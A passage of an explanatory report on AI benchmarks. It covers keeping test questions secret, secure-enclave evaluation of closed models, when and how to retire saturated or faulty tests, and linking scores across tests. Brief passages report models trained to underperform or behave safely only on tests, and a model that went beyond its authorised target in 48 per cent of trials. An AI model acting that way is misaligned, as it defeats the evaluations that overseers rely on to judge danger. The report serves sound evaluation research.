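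AITE's first tasks test ordinary skill, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* described the platform as focused on safety. NIST warns that scores on so few tasks are weak evidence of performance on other data. AITE also has not shown that it can attract the models people most want to compare. Face recognition companies send software to NIST because customers ask for the results. There is no comparable demand for AITE scores yet, and the developer of a leading commercial model would risk a far more valuable product by submitting it.

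### Closed models: who has to trust whom?

A tester who uses a commercial model through an interface, as most people do, sends the test questions to the developer's computers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer receives the questions in readable form. They may end up in later training data even if nobody intends it. The developer could instead send the tester the model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. But weights take an enormous investment to produce, and a thief who copied them could run the model without its owner's restrictions.

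Testers have mostly relied on contracts and on no-logging agreements, in which the developer promises not to keep the questions. These are cheap and work with any model, including the largest. But the tester can't see whether the developer's systems delete everything, so a no-logging agreement protects the test only if the developer is honest and careful.

A tester can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them on its own machines. According to NIST, several of the models CAISI has assessed are open-weight, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and two versions of GLM from the Chinese company Z.ai. For closed models, CAISI has agreements with developers that give it access before release. If a developer also agreed to put the weights on a government computer, the questions would stay secret, but the government would have to guard the model against theft.

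Secure enclaves could make it unnecessary to hand over either the questions or the weights. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the company that owns the computer can't read it. A test in an enclave works roughly like this:

1. One party rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave with software that both parties have agreed on.
2. The chip calculates a hash of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
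3. Each party compares the hash with the one it expects. This step is called attestation.
4. If the hashes match, the developer sends in the model and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted.
5. Both parties approve the code for the test. The enclave runs it, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

The code in the last step causes a problem because each party may have trade secrets in its own code and fear that the other's code will secretly send data out. Trask and colleagues address this by letting each party black out sensitive passages, while a program checks that those passages use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere. The tester can then be fairly confident that the hidden code is harmless without reading it.

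Purely cryptographic methods would remove the need to trust a chip. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. It is still far too slow to be practical for large language models, whereas Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of enclaves at less than 5 per cent.

### Two trials and a research agreement

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for such collaborations, tried the method in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). In place of secret material, the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took about 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took just over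 one minute, and agreeing what to run took the rest.

In March 2026, CAISI signed an agreement with OpenMined for joint research on evaluating AI when the model, the data or the test has to stay confidential (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). They plan to use PySyft, OpenMined's software from the 2024 trial, and to draw on the findings for voluntary standards and advice. NIST's examples of what might be measured are AI's effects on workers and productivity, not dangerous capabilities. The agreement does not require any AI developer to take part.

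Google DeepMind went further in August 2026, announcing a test of a commercial model with secret questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, a non-profit that audits AI, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on reserve questions from AILuminate, a safety test. No model had processed these questions before, and they covered hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the model's responses.

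Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or OpenMined, acknowledge several weaknesses in this pilot. Some of Google's code was too hard to convert into approved functions, so outsiders couldn't fully inspect it, and AVERI accepted this. The surest way to confirm what a hash stands for is to rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy, but outsiders can't do that. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

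An enclave is safe as long as the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer don't conspire against the user. In this pilot, Google owned the model, the cloud and the verification service, so the testers still had to trust the company they were testing. Cheating would have been much harder for Google than under a no-logging agreement, though. A cloud owned by someone else and an independent verifier would fix much of this problem.

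The pilot model also fitted on a single graphics processor. The largest models need many linked processors, which Trask and colleagues leave for future work. Testing AI agents may be even harder, because the method depends on controlling what leaves the enclave, and an agent that browses the live web has to send messages out of it.

Secrecy matters on ordinary tests because a developer could train a model to score too high. On safety tests it also matters because, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out, a developer who knows the test could train the model to underperform on its tasks, or to behave safely only on them. The paper proposes special hardware that would hide the test from the developer and the model from the tester, and would also prove that the tested model is the right one.

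### The case for open tests

All this protection makes mistakes harder to find. Outside researchers found the mistakes in the telephone speech test's transcripts only because they had the recordings and the answer key. On a sequestered test, only the steward or the data provider could have found them. AITE's genome result is a small example of this difficulty. The model may have misread the images, the instructions may have confused it, or the scoring may be faulty. Outsiders can't look at the questions, and they can't run the model on similar ones because it isn't named.

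Open tests are also useful to more people. A student can run one without asking permission. A developer can study each failure, whereas a hidden test gives them a score with little explanation.

Hiding a test also means that readers have to trust its steward and take much of the result on faith. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting AI's most consequential outputs "entirely on the basis of institutional faith". Governments sometimes make that trust harder. A September 2026 settlement required the Trump administration to give a non-profit documents about its voluntary AI testing framework, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key ones. CAISI also stopped publishing for a time in 2026.

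An open test of a model trained on the web may no longer measure what it was built to measure. Anyone could have replicated ERNIE's high scores, but that would only have reproduced the effect of the leaks. A faulty question on a hidden test will often lower every system's score by about the same amount, whereas a leak helps only the systems exposed to it. Faults don't always affect systems equally, as the bias in TREC's pools shows, but a hidden test with some errors is usually a better guide than an error-free one that has leaked.

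Without revealing live questions, a steward can also publish the scoring program, sample questions and the uncertainty of each score. It can let independent experts inspect the rest in confidence, and release old questions once it has replaced them. NIST already does some of this for its face tests and AITE. Confidential inspection matters most, because without it nobody outside can find an error until the test is out of use.

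### Matching the arrangement to the use

Writing new questions for each round is the best choice for research communities that meet regularly, if somebody will pay for it. Everyone can examine the material afterwards, and participants keep their own systems. Publishing the questions but hiding the answers is adequate for contests with modest stakes, particularly if the answers are hard to work out and the organiser limits how often people see their scores.

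A partly private test set suits cases where people want to use a test every day and cite its results publicly. They can develop on the open part, and the steward can confirm important claims on the private part, if that part is large enough and no sponsor has seen it. Keeping it private won't stop it from saturating.

Sequestering data is worthwhile when the material is illegal, dangerous or private, or when buyers and governments will act on the scores. It works best for software that a steward can run on its own machines, including open-weight models. For closed models, an enclave with independent verification would be the nearest equivalent, but nobody has yet shown it working with the largest ones. Until then, a tester of those models has to either persuade the developer to hand over the weights or accept the developer's promise not to keep the questions. A tester who relies on a promise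 would be prudent to use each secret question on a closed model only once.

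## When should a test be retired?

Hiding a test helps keep its questions from leaking, but models still get better at answering them, and any mistakes in the answer key remain. The steward eventually has to retire the test, which often happens late or not at all. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the delay to incentives. Developers have little reason to abandon a test that makes their models look good, and a test's creators have put work and reputation into it. Switching tests also interrupts a leaderboard and makes earlier claims harder to compare.

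### Grounds for retirement

San Joaquin and colleagues reviewed the literature on AI benchmarks and drew up seven grounds.

| Ground | What has gone wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The best systems score near the ceiling | GSM8K, the school mathematics test |
| Contamination | Models have seen the questions or answers | A model that recites test questions |
| Statistical bias | An unbalanced set of questions rewards a crude strategy | A test of spotting anomalies in which almost every item is normal |
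| Faulty answers | The answer key contains too many errors | The virology part of MMLU, with errors in 57 per cent of the questions that reviewers analysed |
| Obsolete task | The task no longer matters, or systems have solved it | Making words from a jumble of letters |
| Broken assumptions | The test simplifies reality in a way that no longer makes sense | Finding one fact in a long text, when real uses require combining several |
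| Changed meanings | Words or labels have changed their meaning since the test came out | Labels that depend on social conventions |

The list sets no numerical limits, such as a maximum number of wrong answers. San Joaquin and colleagues want the list to work like case law, with precedents building up as people decide real cases.

If questions have leaked or the set is unbalanced, a steward can often fix the test by removing or replacing questions, which the paper calls partial deprecation. If the task is obsolete or an assumption behind the test is broken, the steward usually has to retire the whole test. Wrong answers in the answer key can lead to either partial deprecation or full retirement. Reviewers found errors in about 6.5 per cent of MMLU's questions overall, so its steward could drop the virology part and correct the rest.

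Errors in a test can also hide how close it is to saturation. If a perfect model lost a point on each of those errors, it would score only about 93.5 per cent on MMLU. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) describes MMLU as saturated once leading models consistently scored above 90 per cent. Those models probably had much less room left to improve than their scores suggested.

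### Assess, report, notify

San Joaquin and colleagues propose a procedure in three stages. First, someone assesses the test by regularly checking the top scores, published criticism and complaints from users. The test's creators normally do this, but some tests no longer have anyone maintaining them, so a government agency or industry group may do it instead. An outside body should consult the creators and let them appeal. At a minimum, the creators should have a person to contact, a deadline for the decision, and the chance to propose a partial retirement instead of a full one.

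The body then publishes a report with the affected version, the reasons for retirement, the timetable, a suggested replacement if there is one, and guidance on how to read old results. Finally, it notifies users through the channels where the test was first announced and clearly marks the test as retired, as journals do with retracted papers.

The paper includes two sample reports that describe real flaws in a programming test called SWE-bench, but invented decisions about what to do with it. In one, an agency announces in May 2025 that it will partly retire the test in November. Six months gives people time to switch, but it is a long time in a field where one of the hardest mathematics tests written for AI went from a top score of 5 per cent to saturation in 14 months.

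San Joaquin and colleagues also want the European Union's AI Office to review tests of dangerous capabilities, such as biological ones, and publish a list of those that developers should stop using. Companies selling models in the EU would then have to update their published documents by a set date.

In one of their imagined cases, a university group has created a test of whether models can help make controlled chemicals. The group has run out of money and doesn't answer a request to withdraw the test, so after a fixed wait a safety institute adds the test to its list. In another version, the institute acts first because the matter is urgent. The group then appeals and produces a corrected test, and the institute directs readers to it.

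An official list of withdrawn tests would make it harder for a company to keep quoting a discredited one. But the agency could also withdraw a test because it is inconvenient, so the published reasons and the right of appeal are essential. Readers might also assume that any test not on the list is sound, even if the agency has never reviewed it.

### Measuring saturation

Saturation looks like the easiest ground to automate because it depends only on scores. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define it as the point where chance could explain the differences between the top models and their scores are near the highest level observed. Their saturation index, S, compares the best model with the fifth best. If these models score s₁ and s₅ (as fractions) on m questions, the calculation is:

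SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap between the two models, so R measures the gap in standard errors. S is near 1 when chance could easily produce the gap and near 0 when chance is unlikely to produce it. Akhtar and colleagues call S high from 0.7 to 0.9 and very high above 0.9. They call it low from 0.01 to 0.3 and very low below 0.01.

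Suppose a test has 500 questions, the best model scores 95 per cent and the fifth scores 92. Akhtar and colleagues set m by default to the square root of the number of questions, about 22 here. They do this because their tests range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise appear to have almost no noise. The default gives a standard error of 0.074, so R is 0.41 and S is 0.85. Setting m to 500 instead gives a standard error of 0.016, so R is 1.93 and S is 0.02.

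Even the figure for all 500 questions may exaggerate the noise. The formula treats the two models as if they had answered separate sets of questions, but they answered the same ones and probably got many of the same ones wrong. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, R would be 2.7.

| Calculation for the same two scores | R | S | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of 500 | 0.41 | 0.85 | High |
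| All 500 questions | 1.93 | 0.02 | Low |
| All 500 questions, results correlated at 0.5 | 2.69 | Under 0.001 | Very low |

The "low" label is odd in itself, because Akhtar and colleagues also use a conventional significance test, under which two models are too close to separate if R is 1.96 or less. With all 500 questions, R is just below that limit, so the same result counts as low saturation even though the test finds no reliable difference between the models.

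If a steward automatically retired every test with S above 0.7, the decision on this one would therefore depend on a setting that the scores can't determine. When Akhtar and colleagues switched from the square root to the full number of questions, only 18 per cent of their benchmarks stayed in the same category, though most moved only to a neighbouring one. Their ranking by saturation changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the index is better suited to deciding which tests to review first than which to retire.

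S also doesn't distinguish a solved test from one that every model does badly on. A test on which five models all score about 40 per cent would have a high S. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and point out that such a test may become useful again when models improve, so a steward who looked only at S might discard it too soon.

Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, does not formally retire tests. The bank's researchers wanted to compare 288 models using 452 published tests, so Hudson gave each test a weight that changes over time. The weight is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1, which measure how widely the top ten recent models' scores are spread, how many recent models have a score, and how new those models are. For example, a test with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.054. When a test becomes saturated, its weight automatically falls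 towards zero.

This is convenient for a buyer with hundreds of tests to combine. But developers choose which scores to publish, so they can reduce a test's weight by no longer reporting it. Nobody has to explain why a test has lost influence, either, which would be a serious drawback for a test that governments rely on.

### What 60 tests have in common

Akhtar and colleagues applied their index to 60 text-based tests of language models and found high or very high saturation in 29. Among tests less than two years old, 43 per cent were saturated, compared with 55 per cent of those over five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but when the researchers analysed many characteristics together, a test's age and its number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

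The finding about size is partly a result of the method. More questions make the standard error smaller, which makes R larger and S lower, even if the models' scores stay the same. Larger tests can detect smaller differences, so the advice to write more questions is sound, but the finding doesn't show that models take longer to master large tests.

Akhtar and colleagues found that public and private tests were saturated to a similar degree, and concluded that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation. That is plausible, since a secret question doesn't stay difficult for ever. However, only four of the 60 tests were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, that would have been weak evidence that secrecy helps, because there would be a 7 per cent chance of that result if private tests saturated at the overall rate of 48 per cent. The study also measured only whether scores had bunched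 together. It didn't measure whether they were honest, and keeping scores honest is the main reason to keep a test private.

Tests written by experts seemed to last longer than others of a similar age. Multilingual tests also appeared to last longer, but they were on average 16 months younger than the English ones, which explains much of the difference.

### Four ways to end a test

TREC's current tracks compete with new proposals for a place, so a track can end even when nothing is wrong with it. Its test collections remain available, and NIST decides separately whether people should still use them. The TREC-8 collection, from 1999, has outlasted the 2021 passage collection.

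NIST's speech tests had no such routine. The meeting series just stopped, and researchers were still reporting results on the 2000 telephone test about 20 years later.

Only one user of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI, has published an explicit retirement notice for it. The test has 500 real problems from open-source software. A model receives the code and a description of the problem and writes a fix, which hidden programs check. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the set and asked other developers to do the same. It gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

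The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test was at fault. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Many of the checking programs required details that the problem description didn't mention. One rejected correct fixes unless they contained a function called "get_annotation".

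That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4 per cent of the test. A model that solved all the rest would score 83.6 per cent, not far above the actual record. To score much higher, it would have to guess the unstated details or remember them from its training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and further checks found traces of the test in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A higher score near the top of the table might therefore show only that a model remembers more of the test.

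OpenAI was not a neutral judge, since it had created the test and competed on it. But the test problems are public, so anyone can check OpenAI's examples. OpenAI recommended using SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found less contamination, but still some.

Epoch AI took a milder course, labelling its results page for the test, *SWE-bench Verified*, "Flawed" but keeping it online with a history of changes. Epoch had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the problems were faulty, well below the share implied by OpenAI's audit. In February 2026 it upgraded the tools and working environment it gives models in this test, and scores improved significantly. A plateau in scores can therefore come from the testing setup as well as from the models or the questions.

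### How FrontierMath reached its ceiling

Epoch has also had to revise and then effectively retire part of its own test, FrontierMath. In July 2025 it added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems. The top score was then about 5 per cent, and Epoch suggested that AI might be unable to solve some of the problems for decades, according to henry (2026) in an article for the Chinese technology site QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

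The first trouble was faulty problems. OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models, and Epoch AI began an audit in which AI models picked out suspect problems and mathematicians checked them. In a notice of 11 May 2026 on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI warned of fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out a month later. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrections and 12 removals across all four tiers, together affecting 42 per cent of the original 350 problems.

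This was a partial retirement much like the one San Joaquin and colleagues describe, with a public warning, a new version number and the old version still on record. The original problems had been in use since late 2024, which shows how long errors can survive in a hidden test. OpenAI's access to much of the material may well have helped it notice the errors.

The corrected Tier 4 had 43 problems and lasted about three months. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0 per cent, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2 per cent and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. In September 2026 Astra solved the only problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. Saturation seems to reflect real ability, at least in this case.

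Epoch's decision doesn't match the saturation index. For the best and worst of those three scores, S is 0.43 ("moderate") when calculated with the square root of 43 and 0.004 ("very low") with all 43 problems. Tier 4 could still separate Astra from Sol, but it had almost no room to show that a later model was better than Astra. A steward needs time to build a successor, so the room left above the top score is a more useful warning than the current gap between models.

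Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes one of Epoch's newer tests, a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were all still unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in a form that a computer can check. There were no answers to leak when the test began, and no answer key that could be wrong, although a problem statement could still contain an error. Astra had solved two of the 68 by the time henry wrote about it.

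### When the test is for danger

When a test of a dangerous capability saturates, people lose a way of showing that a model lacks that capability, rather than a way of ranking models, as with a mathematics test.

Such tests work by ruling out dangerous abilities. Suppose that anyone able to carry out a certain kind of attack could answer at least 80 per cent of a set of technical questions. A model that scores 30 per cent, after testers have made a serious effort to bring out its full ability, very probably can't carry out the attack. A model that scores 98 per cent may be able to, or it may know the theory but fail at practical steps that the questions don't cover, so the test can no longer rule out the danger.

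A test can separate dangerous models from harmless ones only if its questions are the right difficulty. If they are harder than the attack, a dangerous model might fail too, so a low score means little. If they are too easy, harmless models also pass. Suppose a dangerous model would pass 90% of the time, a harmless one would pass 10% of the time, and the two are equally likely before the test. A model that fails is then nine times as likely to be harmless as dangerous. Once almost every new model passes, dangerous or not, a pass barely changes the odds that a model is dangerous.

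Companies attach consequences to these results. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) quotes the definition in Anthropic's 2025 safety policy, which says evaluations should give early warning before a model reaches a dangerous capability. SWE-bench Verified began as part of such a scheme. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the ability to complete software tasks unaided was a key part of the "Medium" level of risk from autonomous models in the company's safety framework.

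Errors in the answer key are particularly harmful in danger tests because they make a model look safer than it is. If a company had set its alarm threshold at 90 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a highly capable model with no knowledge of the unstated details would have scored no higher than about 84 per cent and never triggered it. Leaked answers usually make a model look more dangerous than it is and cause false alarms. A steward of danger tests should therefore treat answer-key errors as more urgent than it would in an ordinary ranking.

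OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A company's safety policy might require extra protection for models that score above 70 per cent on such a test, and still stronger protection for models that could break into well-defended networks. A perfect score would trigger the first requirement, but it would not show how close the model is to the higher level, and a much more capable successor would get the same score.

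The cautious course is to assume that the model has reached the higher level until a harder test shows otherwise. A company may prefer its experts' judgement, especially if the extra protection is expensive, but outsiders can't check a judgement as easily as a score. San Joaquin and colleagues ask that a retirement notice come with a replacement test if one exists. For danger tests, a steward should have the replacement ready before the old test saturates.

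A test of dangerous tendencies can become less useful once models stop failing it. OpenAI built one to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without the usual safeguards, and Astra did so in none. How reassuring Astra's result is depends partly on the number of trials. A model that misbehaves 3 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of scoring zero over 100 trials. And if every later model also scores zero, the test won't show which of them is safest.

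### Old tests worth keeping

Some saturated tests are useful as regression tests, which check that a new version of a system can still do what the old one did. El Filali and Bedar say that hard tests normally come to be used this way. Developers first use them to look for progress, and once their systems score close to 100 per cent, they watch for a drop in the score that would mean a change has broken something.

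The best tests to keep for detecting lost skills are cheap to run, have reliable answers, cover work that people still depend on and contain plenty of questions. Tier 4 has 43 problems, so each extra failure lowers the score by 2.3 points, and a small drop could easily be due to chance. A leaked test is a poor choice because a model may still produce memorized answers after it has lost the skill.

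Repeating a solved test can also reveal differences in reliability that a single run would not show. A system that succeeds on 99 per cent of attempts has about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding ten times in a row, while one that succeeds on 90 per cent has only about a 35 per cent chance. For an AI agent that works without supervision, that difference may matter more than skill at a harder task.

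A danger test that the leading models have saturated can still rule out the danger in smaller and cheaper models, because those models can still score low. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend separate lists of retired tests for different uses, so an agency could retire a test for the most advanced models and keep it for the rest.

Some old tests are worth storing unused. IBM could check its speech recogniser for overfitting in 2017 only because some old test sets had lain unused. Publishing retired questions lets outsiders find errors in them, but a steward that publishes them all can no longer run this kind of check, so it makes sense to publish most and keep a few sealed.

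## How can a trend continue when the test changes?

When a steward replaces a test, someone has to put the old and new scores on a common scale before anyone can compare them. Measurement specialists call this linking. Without it, a company whose safety policy sets a threshold on the old test no longer knows when to act.

### Running both tests on the same systems

The most direct method takes three steps:

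1. The steward picks systems that differ widely in ability, including some near any threshold that matters.
2. It runs all of them on both tests under the same conditions.
3. It works out which scores on the two tests correspond.

Suppose ten models average 80 per cent on the old test, with a spread (standard deviation) of 5 points, and 40 per cent on the new one, with a spread of 10. The simplest conversion matches scores that are the same number of spreads from the average:

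new score = 40 + (10 / 5) × (old score − 80)

An old threshold of 85 then becomes 40 + 2 × 5 = 50.

This figure is rough because it is based on only ten models. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9, the converted threshold has a standard error of about 2 points, so the right value could easily be from 46 to 54. The formula also uses only averages and spreads, so it would still give 50 if the best models on the old test were the worst on the new one. The steward therefore has to check first that both tests rank the models in much the same order.

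Converting old scores to new ones becomes inaccurate when the best models score near the old test's maximum. Two models that both score 97 on the old test convert to 74 on the new one, although one might score 60 if it took the new test and the other 90. Bunching near the maximum also shrinks the spread of old scores, which makes the conversion too steep for weaker models. A steward should therefore run both tests while the old one can still separate the best systems.

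The conversion also fails if the new test measures different abilities. Suppose the old test covers chemistry facts and the new one covers planning experiments. Scores on the two tests may rise together across ten general-purpose models, which will make the conversion look sound. But a later model that is strong on facts and weak at planning might score 90 on the old test and 45 on the new one, crossing the old threshold but not the converted one. That may be the right outcome if planning is the real danger, but the steward will then have changed the standard without announcing it.

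### Carrying questions over

The second method works even if the old systems no longer exist:

1. The steward keeps a block of old questions secret and mixes it into the new test.
2. It compares the new systems' results on that block with the earlier systems' results. The difference measures progress.
3. It compares the new systems' results on the block with their results on the fresh questions. That difference shows how much harder or easier the fresh questions are.

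If earlier systems averaged 60 per cent on the block of repeated questions, and new systems average 70 per cent on that block but 55 per cent on the fresh questions, the systems have improved and the test has become harder. Someone looking only at the raw scores would have inferred a decline. NIST uses the same idea in its progress sets for speaker and language recognition.

### Giving every question a difficulty

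Psychologists developed item response theory to separate people's ability from the difficulty of the tests they take, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* explains. In a common version, the probability that a system answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of answering correctly rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the system has a 50 per cent chance. If a is 1, the chance is 73 per cent when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88 per cent when it is two units above, and 27 per cent when it is one unit below.

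To link tests this way, an analyst:

1. collects results in which the tests share some systems or some questions;
2. has a computer find the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduce those results;
3. fixes the zero and the unit of the scale, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would change no prediction;
4. adds new systems and questions as they arrive, and fits the model again.

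Whole tests can take the place of questions. Suppose a is 1 for tests X and Y, and model A scores 88 per cent on X and 50 per cent on Y. Y is then two units harder than X. Model B took only Y and scored 27 per cent, so its ability is one unit below Y's difficulty and one unit above X's. It would probably score about 73 per cent on X. This calculation would be impossible if no system had taken both tests and the tests had no questions in common.

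### How NAEP has kept its trend

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American schoolchildren, has used all three methods. Its reading trend goes back to 1971 and its mathematics trend to 1973. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), part of the US Department of Education, runs two NAEP assessments. The main one changes with what schools teach, while the long-term trend test changes as little as possible. *After years of declines, young students show gains in reading and math* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that many of the long-term test's questions date from the 1970s.

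Those questions are useful only while they stay out of lessons. Teachers would gain little by coaching pupils on them, because each child answers just three 15-minute sections and NAEP reports no individual scores. After each round, analysts fit a single statistical model to the results from that round and the previous one, according to NCES's *About the NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment*. The 1973 mathematics test shared too few questions with later tests for this method, so NCES could only extrapolate the 1973 average score and advises caution in using it.

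NAEP's staff became much more careful after a failure in 1986. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes how that year's reading results showed a substantial fall since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds, but a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. The Educational Testing Service, which administered the test, delayed the results by more than five months while it looked for a cause. The organisers had changed the order and context of the questions, held the test 22 days earlier in the year and asked pupils more background questions.

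*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that a panel of 15 experts blamed these changes. But one member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, thought the decline was real and pointed to changes in teaching, such as a move away from phonics. The chairman, Edward Haertel, answered that curricula don't change fast enough to explain so large a drop.

To settle the matter, NAEP gave students both the 1984 and the 1986 tests in 1988, as Rothman (1988) describes in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*. The analysis found that reading had declined slightly in 1986 and recovered by 1988, so Chall was perhaps partly right. But most of the apparent fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context, and NAEP still left the 1986 results out of its trend. The analysts' report advised, "When measuring change, do not change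 the measure", as quoted by Rothman (1990) in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, and recommended that new questions count towards the trend only after two consecutive rounds. NAEP then separated the trend test from the main one.

Even an unchanged question can become easier or harder. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* cites a science question about acid rain that pupils found easier over the years, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because they knew more science. In 2025 some children ticked or circled the answer ovals instead of filling them in, so the scanner recorded their answers as missing. NCES had people read the worst-affected booklets by hand.

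A test that never changes also gradually stops matching what schools teach, so NAEP has had to change. In 2004 it replaced outdated material, removed questions on other subjects and began to allow extra time and other help for pupils who needed it. NCES randomly assigned pupils to the old or new version. About 14,000 took the old version in each subject, while about 24,000 took the new reading test and 22,000 the new mathematics test, according to NCES's *NAEP 2004 Trends in Academic Progress*. Nine-year-olds scored lower on the new version. NCES's *2004 Bridge Study* attributes the differences entirely to including pupils whom the old rules would have excluded, and concludes that the trend could continue.

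In 2017 the main NAEP mathematics test moved from paper to tablets, and NCES linked the two versions in stages. It first used questions common to both years to compare the 2015 and 2017 paper tests. It then used randomly equivalent groups of pupils to compare paper with tablets, as NCES's *About the NAEP Mathematics Assessment* explains. Pupils did worse on tablets, so NCES applied a national adjustment.

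Louisiana's school superintendent, John White, objected that one adjustment might not suit every state. Chalkbeat's *Did computer testing muddle this year's NAEP results?* reports that Louisiana's fourth-grade reading score fell by 4.6 points, but would have fallen by only 1.6 on the paper results. NCES replied that the difference was not statistically significant. *Digital Assessment Mode Effects in K-12*, a later analysis of about 930,000 students, mostly supports NCES but doesn't settle the question for any one state. It found that after a national adjustment, the remaining differences between groups of students, such as boys and girls or richer and poorer children, were small.

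Linking doesn't always succeed. When NAEP's writing test went digital, pupils' performance changed enough to justify a new trend line, according to Education Week's *NAEP* (2018).

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI researchers have begun to borrow these methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a version of item response theory to whole benchmarks:

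score = σ(α(C − D))

C is a model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. To make the overlaps stronger, they dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

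On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 a year. No single benchmark could have shown the whole trend, because early models score near zero on hard tests and later models score near 100 per cent on easy ones.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their method. A single number can't describe a model that is good at some things and poor at others. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test that involves images. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models yet score well on them. Because results on individual questions are often unavailable, the method uses average scores, so splitting a benchmark in two would double its influence. Many of the scores came from outside sources that had tested models in different ways.

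They also tried using the scale to detect sudden acceleration. In simulations, it usually picked up a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but gave a false alarm in 38 per cent of runs with no acceleration.

Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. In 2026 it adopted a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). That is 24 points above GPT-5, slightly more than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

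An index like this suits broad questions about how fast AI is improving. It is a poor way to carry a threshold for one dangerous skill from an old test to a new one, because a model with an ordinary average score can still be exceptional at that skill.

### Which questions does a score speak for?

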